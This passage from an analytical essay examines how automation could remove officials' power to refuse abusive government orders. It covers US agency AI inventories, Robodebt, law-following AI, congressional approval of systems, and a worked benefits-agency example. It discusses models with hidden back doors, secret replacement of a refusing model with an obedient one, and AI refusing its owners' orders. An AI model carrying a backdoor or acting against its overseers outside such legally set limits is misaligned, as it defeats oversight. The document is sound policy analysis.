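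Altman has reportedly described three possible endgames to his staff. An international body could inspect all the leading labs, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. The labs could merge their research in an international consortium modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, an idea he credits to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Or one developer could get so far ahead that it destroyed its rivals' computing power or deprived them of it. The News International, citing a report in The Information, says that he prefers inspection and called the last option terrible, but also told staff that OpenAI must not fall behind.

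A consortium of many countries would merge the labs, as a national project would. Its large membership would create security problems, but no single president could command it. Amodei similarly prefers joint oversight by democracies. A national project could have some of the consortium's protection if courts, legislators and allied governments had the right to inspect it, which is roughly what Davidson and colleagues mean by empowering several actors against coups. But a government would most likely create a national project in an emergency, when it would be least willing to let others inspect it.

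### A party that companies can't refuse

China's government can discipline very large companies. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks the authorities halted the stock market listing of his payments company, Ant Group, which was due two days later and would have been the largest in history. They fined Alibaba $2.8 billion the next year. The state has also taken a 1% stake in the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the stake gives it the right to appoint a director. Developers of public AI services must register with the authorities and make sure that their models' answers are politically acceptable.

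No Chinese AI developer seems likely to overpower its government in the way Cotra fears, but the Communist Party faces no comparable check. A 2017 law requires organisations to assist with intelligence work, and a Chinese company that wanted Anthropic's two limits would have no court like Judge Lin's to protect it. Companies can sue government agencies in China and occasionally win, but the courts answer to the party. In January 2017 the country's most senior judge told his colleagues to resist the "erroneous" Western idea of judicial independence.

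Ministries and provinces within the Chinese state still bargain over policy and protect their own budgets, much as Downs would have predicted. The party also needs its technology companies for growth and for AI itself, which may be why Xi Jinping invited Ma to a meeting of business leaders in February 2025. But these limits on the party's power depend on its need for officials and entrepreneurs. As in the conditional argument about any government, they would weaken if AI could do those people's work, and China has no elections or independent courts to restrain the party instead.

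The Chinese case also complicates the choice between one American project and several. A leader in Beijing wouldn't need an alliance with a company, because the party can already give companies orders. This makes an autocracy's lead in AI especially dangerous, and people who want a single American project often argue that it would keep the United States ahead. But such a project would also make it easier for a president and a developer to combine, which is the other large route on nonplus's list. How much weight to give each danger depends partly on whether merging the American labs would speed them up. It might well slow them down, because competition now pushes them along.

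## How fast staff are being replaced, and what could take over their power to refuse

How soon a government could do without its officials depends partly on how much of their work software already does. The United States publishes the most detailed figures, which suggest that agencies have so far used AI mostly to support officials' work and seldom to replace them.

### What American agencies use AI for

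US federal agencies must report their uses of AI each year to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. As of 13 April 2026, the combined inventory for 2025 listed 3,611 uses, 1,818 of them in operation or in trials, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026).

Estimates of the growth in federal AI use cases from 2024 to 2025 differ. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts it at 105%, from 1,757 in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%, which fits the 2024 total of 2,133 in CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026). The lower 2024 total is probably an early count that missed late reports. The Brookings researcher told FedScoop that the growth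 probably reflected both greater use of AI and better reporting, and also cited NASA as a factor.

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which tabulates OMB's file, lists 758 uses in science, 424 in administration, 285 in law enforcement and 56 in benefits processing. Many of these are unrelated to anyone's power to refuse an order. In *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) are troubled by how many entries would hand sensitive government functions to AI. But agencies had not yet deployed 1,479 of the listed uses, and had already retired 314.

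The inventory's closest count of systems that make decisions is the number labeled "high-impact", which agencies apply when the software's output is the principal basis for a decision with serious consequences for someone. They gave the label to 445 uses, or about 12%, and 130 of those are in law enforcement.

That number is a poor guide to how many decisions software makes. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of the 445, including a tool that summarises patients' records, which seems to assist staff rather than decide for them. Other systems may influence decisions too much to count as mere help. The Biden administration's label covered any system that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. After the Trump administration narrowed the test, 32 uses that Brookings could trace from one year to the next lost their label, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice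 Department. Some of these sort threats for FBI field offices, and an agent who reads only the top of the list may never see the threats the software ranked lowest.

Agencies must test high-impact systems and give people a way to challenge the results. AI Analytics' tabulation gives their answers for all 445.

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
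| Testing before use | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Human failsafe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Way to appeal | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

An agency that gave no answer may still have the safeguard. But Brookings found that even among high-impact systems already in operation, more than 85% were missing some of the required information.

The inventory also leaves out the agencies that matter most for the president's list, because the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to report. Other agencies can omit national security uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report ordinary commercial products in bulk. Brookings notes that the figures also exclude any use of AI by the Department of Government Efficiency.

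The inventory also doesn't count jobs, so it can't show whether software took over the work of the people who left the federal workforce in 2025. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), legal scholars who worry a great deal about automated government, agree in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* that AI hasn't yet transformed the executive branch. They expect the executive branch to keep adopting software more slowly than companies do.

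### Britain, private firms and AI developers

*The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) reports that, according to British officials, text written by a language model had already entered an act of Parliament, and the officials had decided not to publicise it. Most of Dunn's sources are anonymous, so readers can't check much of what they say. The Treasury also used AI to analyse departments' funding bids in the June 2025 spending review.

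Parliament still voted on the act, and ministers still fought over the budgets. But an official who summarises a department's bid by hand can include a fact the Treasury would rather not see. Ministers also hope for savings that would be hard to make without cutting staff. One minister called AI a £45 billion "jackpot" for the public sector, and the review told departments to cut administrative spending by at least 16% in real terms by 2029–30.

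Companies were also at an early stage of adopting AI agents when McKinsey surveyed them in mid-2025. About 23% of respondents said their organisations were scaling up agents somewhere in the business, but no more than 10% said so of any single function, such as finance. Firms have very probably gone further since.

AI developers say they have moved much faster. If Anthropic is roughly right that Claude led about a quarter of its AI research by August 2026, engineers at AI companies could lose their power to refuse well before most civil servants do. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would then protect the public for years from an automated tax office, but not from an AI company whose chief executive no longer needed its engineers.

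### When help becomes replacement

An official can object to a decision only if she sees it before it takes effect, has time to examine it and has the authority to stop it. Software that finds a missing document for her doesn't affect these conditions, but software that stops a payment by itself gives her no chance to object.

Many systems fall between the two. Private insurers in Medicare, the US health insurance scheme for older people, use algorithms to approve and deny treatment. According to Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), this affects about 30 million people, and a newer programme rewards vendors that use AI to quickly reject requests for wasteful treatment. The programme's rules leave the final refusal to a clinician, but the clinician works for a vendor that earns more the more spending it prevents.

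Workload matters as much as formal authority. If an office makes 10,000 automated decisions a day and employs 20 people to approve them, each person has less than a minute per decision. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares people in this position to Chinese emperors. Under the Tang dynasty, the eunuchs who carried military reports gradually gained the power to deliver some quickly and hold others back. The emperor kept the right to decide but no longer controlled what information reached him. An official who can approve a polished draft in a minute will usually do that rather than spend an afternoon rebuilding the file.

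Niu also compared ten countries between 2016 and 2024, and found that as governments put more services online, the public record was less likely to show any AI failure in their countries. This could mean that those governments hid failures better or had fewer. The clearest result depends on only six countries, so it's best to treat it as a suggestion for further research.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, one of Niu's examples, automated away caseworkers' checks without using AI. Its software spread people's annual income evenly over the year, calculated from this that many had claimed too much in benefits, and sent letters demanding the money back. Staff had previously checked such cases with employers. Without that step, the number of letters rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method had no proper legal basis, and some of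 the remaining front-line staff later complained, but the scheme ran until 2019 and wrongly pursued more than 400,000 people.

### Losing track of who is responsible

After a scandal like Robodebt, a court or a parliament has to work out whom to blame. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears because people treat software as if it could be held responsible. Knowing that she can lose her job or go to prison affects what a caseworker does. Threats don't work reliably on software, because an operator can delete whatever makes it respond to them.

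Blaming the nearest human may be no better. Schmitz and Bryson borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system she couldn't control, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The official who has less than a minute per decision is a good example.

Automation also moves discretion from many front-line officials to a few designers and data analysts, some of whom don't work for the government. Brookings found that contractors had helped build 72% of the operational systems whose origins agencies disclosed. Front-line officials have different moral views and can correct each other or refuse for different reasons, a variety that many copies of one system can't provide.

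Schmitz and Bryson don't think any of this is inevitable. They want governments to make a named human answerable for every decision, ensure staff can check the software's results, and avoid AI that weakens an agency's ability to carry out the law or keep the state stable. These rules would have helped with Robodebt, where the results were wrong, but would help less with the president's list, which could be accurate. Schmitz and Bryson partly anticipate this, and suggest testing whether a government with bad intentions could quickly turn a system against the public.

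### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, proposes designing AI agents to refuse to break important laws, even when their owners order them to. Human officials refuse partly because a later government might prosecute them. O'Keefe and colleagues see no reason to expect AI systems to face that pressure unless the law requires designers to build in a substitute. A model that reliably refused would have some advantages over a human official, since nobody could sway it with career rewards or threats.

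But the model needs some authority on what the law is. In the US executive branch, that authority is often the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions agencies treat as binding. In the same Lawfare article, the three scholars list the growing use of such opinions to protect legally doubtful actions among the trends that worry them. If the model followed the office's opinions, one favourable opinion would make every copy comply, as in the earlier example of ten officials who all follow one lawyer. If it followed only court rulings, it would have no answer to most new questions. If it relied on its own reading of the law, the company that trained it would have a large say in what the law meant.

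An order can also be lawful and still abusive, as the president's list might be. O'Keefe concedes that the law will always have gaps and that clever AI systems will be good at finding them. He thinks government AI systems will also need something like good character, which a statute can't define.

A leader who doesn't like the model's refusals can try to change the model. In the earlier calculation, a model that replaced eight of the ten officials and complied only 10% of the time cut the harmful order's chance of success to 8%. If the president also has a 30% chance of secretly replacing the model with one that always obeys, the order's chance of success rises to about 30%. If that chance of replacement is above roughly 37%, the original ten officials restrained the president more.

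An outside body could reduce this danger by keeping a copy of the approved model and checking that the agency was still running it. The body would also have to know that the approved model was sound, and O'Keefe and colleagues say it is an open question how anyone could be confident that a system had no hidden back door. Evaluators inside AI companies might find some back doors. O'Keefe and colleagues also ask whether military AI should have limits that commanders can't easily override, because an enemy who learned about those limits might exploit them.

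### Approval by the legislature

O'Keefe proposes that Congress approve each AI system before agencies use it in prosecutions, domestic intelligence and similar work. This would make it illegal for an agency to secretly replace staff with AI. The law authorising a system could also specify which changes the agency may make. For example, it might allow security fixes but forbid using the system for a new and riskier purpose.

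He compares this to the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. The Senate doesn't confirm caseworkers, because doing so would leave time for little else and one bad caseworker can do only limited harm. A system that does most of a department's work is at least as important as the department's head. Legislators could judge its past conduct much as they judge a nominee's, without writing a definition of good character into law. O'Keefe points out that early Congresses controlled military spending down to the number of troops and their daily rations.

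The proposal depends heavily on definitions. Agencies could develop and test systems without approval, so a long "test" on real cases might amount to deployment. O'Keefe thinks careful drafting can prevent this. The inventory gives some reason to doubt that, because narrowing one phrase let agencies remove the high-impact label from systems used in law enforcement.

Software is also replaced much more often than senior officials are. If developers release a better model every few months, Congress will have to vote repeatedly, leave agencies with old models, or permit updates so broadly that a president can make the kind of replacement Congress meant to prevent. A Congress controlled by the president's party might choose the last option.

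### Equal tools for courts, legislators and inspectors

O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI to favour the executive by default, because the executive can act as a unit and has more tasks to automate. They suggest courts and Congress may need their own AI tools to keep up. Legislators could use them to draft a response to an abuse while it was still happening, and government employees could use them to send anonymous warnings to inspectors general.

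They also ask whether Congress could require the executive's AI systems to help its overseers. A system might obey court orders automatically, answer subpoenas, or send committees continuous reports on its actions. This could replace some of the information that now comes from leaks. The torture at Abu Ghraib, the US-run prison in Iraq, came to light because somebody inside spoke up, but designers will build government AI to keep secrets.

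Automatic compliance would be especially useful because automated offices act so quickly. If a system can stop 20,000 payments in a minute, a judge who needs two weeks to hear the case can usually only order the agency to pay people back. But someone has to install it, and a president who planned to ignore the courts would have a strong reason not to.

A system that reported every suspicion to Congress might also produce so many false alarms that nobody would read them. Rozenshtein doubts that legislators would use such tools against a president of their own party, and improving the tools would not resolve that doubt.

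### Delay and several signatures

Livermore wants people to keep arguing inside government, and Niu proposes a more specific version, which he calls auditable friction. For an important decision, the software would have to show the reviewer each document it found but left out, and explain why. A reviewer of benefit claims could then notice if the system kept ignoring letters from doctors.

Requiring several signatures adds much less restraint than it seems to if everyone reads the same AI summary. Three reviewers will all miss a fact that the summary leaves out, so together they are roughly as likely to refuse as one reviewer. They may also trust the summary too readily, which researchers call automation bias. Giving each reviewer different evidence, or having one work without the software, would make their judgements more independent.

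A compulsory waiting period gives the people affected time to find a lawyer or a journalist, even if no one inside the institution is brave or attentive. It also delays good decisions, so it makes sense to apply it mainly when the government takes something away. A thirty-day wait before stopping a disability payment costs the state a little money, but the same wait before starting one could leave someone unable to pay the rent.

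Most waiting periods also need an exception for emergencies, so Rozenshtein's warning about presidents who declare permanent emergencies applies to them. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open which kinds of bureaucratic friction are essential to liberty and which are only a nuisance.

### Forcing the technology to spread

Buterin's remedy in *Balance of Power* works outside the automated institution. He wants governments to force powerful technology to spread, so that no organisation can keep all its advantages to itself. His precedents include the European Union's rule requiring phones to use the same charging socket, bans on contracts that stop employees from joining competitors, and software licences that oblige people who build on shared code to share their own. He also suggests higher taxes on products whose makers keep the technology closed.

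If rival companies, newspapers and opposition parties had models nearly as good as the government's, they could defend themselves against its cyberattacks and search its published records for abuses. One company would also find it harder to pull so far ahead that no government could do without it. But the president's agency would still have its records and the software to search them, and there would be no analyst who could refuse to do the search.

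The obvious danger is misuse. If each holder of a dangerous model had a one in a thousand chance of using it to cause a disaster (an invented figure), the chance of at least one disaster would be about 0.3% with three holders and about 95% with 3,000. Buterin proposes openly developing defences at the same time, such as more secure software and better detection of new diseases, to make each attempt less likely to succeed. That might work well against hackers, who already face many competent defenders, but less well against an engineered virus. If the defences turn out to be too weak, nobody can recall a model's weights once they've been published.

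Governments could give courts, universities and rival developers supervised access to a model, which would be safer than publishing its weights. But governments would then have to decide who qualified, which is itself a considerable power. O'Keefe and colleagues also list the question of how to prevent misuse without concentrating power in the government.

### One benefits order in three offices

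Suppose a minister orders a benefits agency to stop disability payments to 20,000 people whose bank records suggest hidden income. The law entitles each person to a hearing first, but the minister wants to skip them. The table shows what would happen to the order in an office run by people, an automated office, and an automated office with law-following AI and a thirty-day delay.

| Step | Human office | Automated office | Automated office with both safeguards |
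|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the order | The agency's lawyer can refuse | The lawyer can refuse | The lawyer can refuse |
| Choosing the people | An analyst can refuse | Nobody can refuse | The model can refuse if it recognises that the order is unlawful |
| Checking the files | 100 caseworkers can each refuse | Nobody can refuse | Staff can refuse after reading a sample of 200 files |
| Stopping the money | Payments staff can refuse | Nobody can refuse | A judge can forbid it during the thirty days |
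| Afterwards | A tribunal can restore payments | A tribunal can restore payments | A tribunal can restore payments |

In the human office, a caseworker with 200 files can protect only those 200 people, and her manager may reassign her files. But she may also discover that a claimant's hidden income was money for a parent's funeral. In the automated office, the engineers who maintain the system could refuse to keep it running, but they would probably never see the order, which only the agency's lawyer has to approve.

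With both safeguards, the model could protect all 20,000 people at once by refusing to act without hearings, but it could also fail them all at once. If the agency's lawyer wrote that a letter inviting comments counted as a hearing, and the model accepted the agency's legal opinions, it would process every case. The delay doesn't depend on that opinion, so people would still receive their letters and a judge could reject the opinion before anyone lost money. The delay would have to be set by statute, since a minister who could order the payments stopped could otherwise order the delay shortened.

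Checking a random sample of files works well for finding common faults. If one case in ten was wrong, a sample of 200 would almost certainly include several errors. But if the minister had added 20 political opponents to the list, the sample would miss all of them about 82% of the time. Staff would have a better chance of finding them if the system had to record why it chose each person and who requested any added name.
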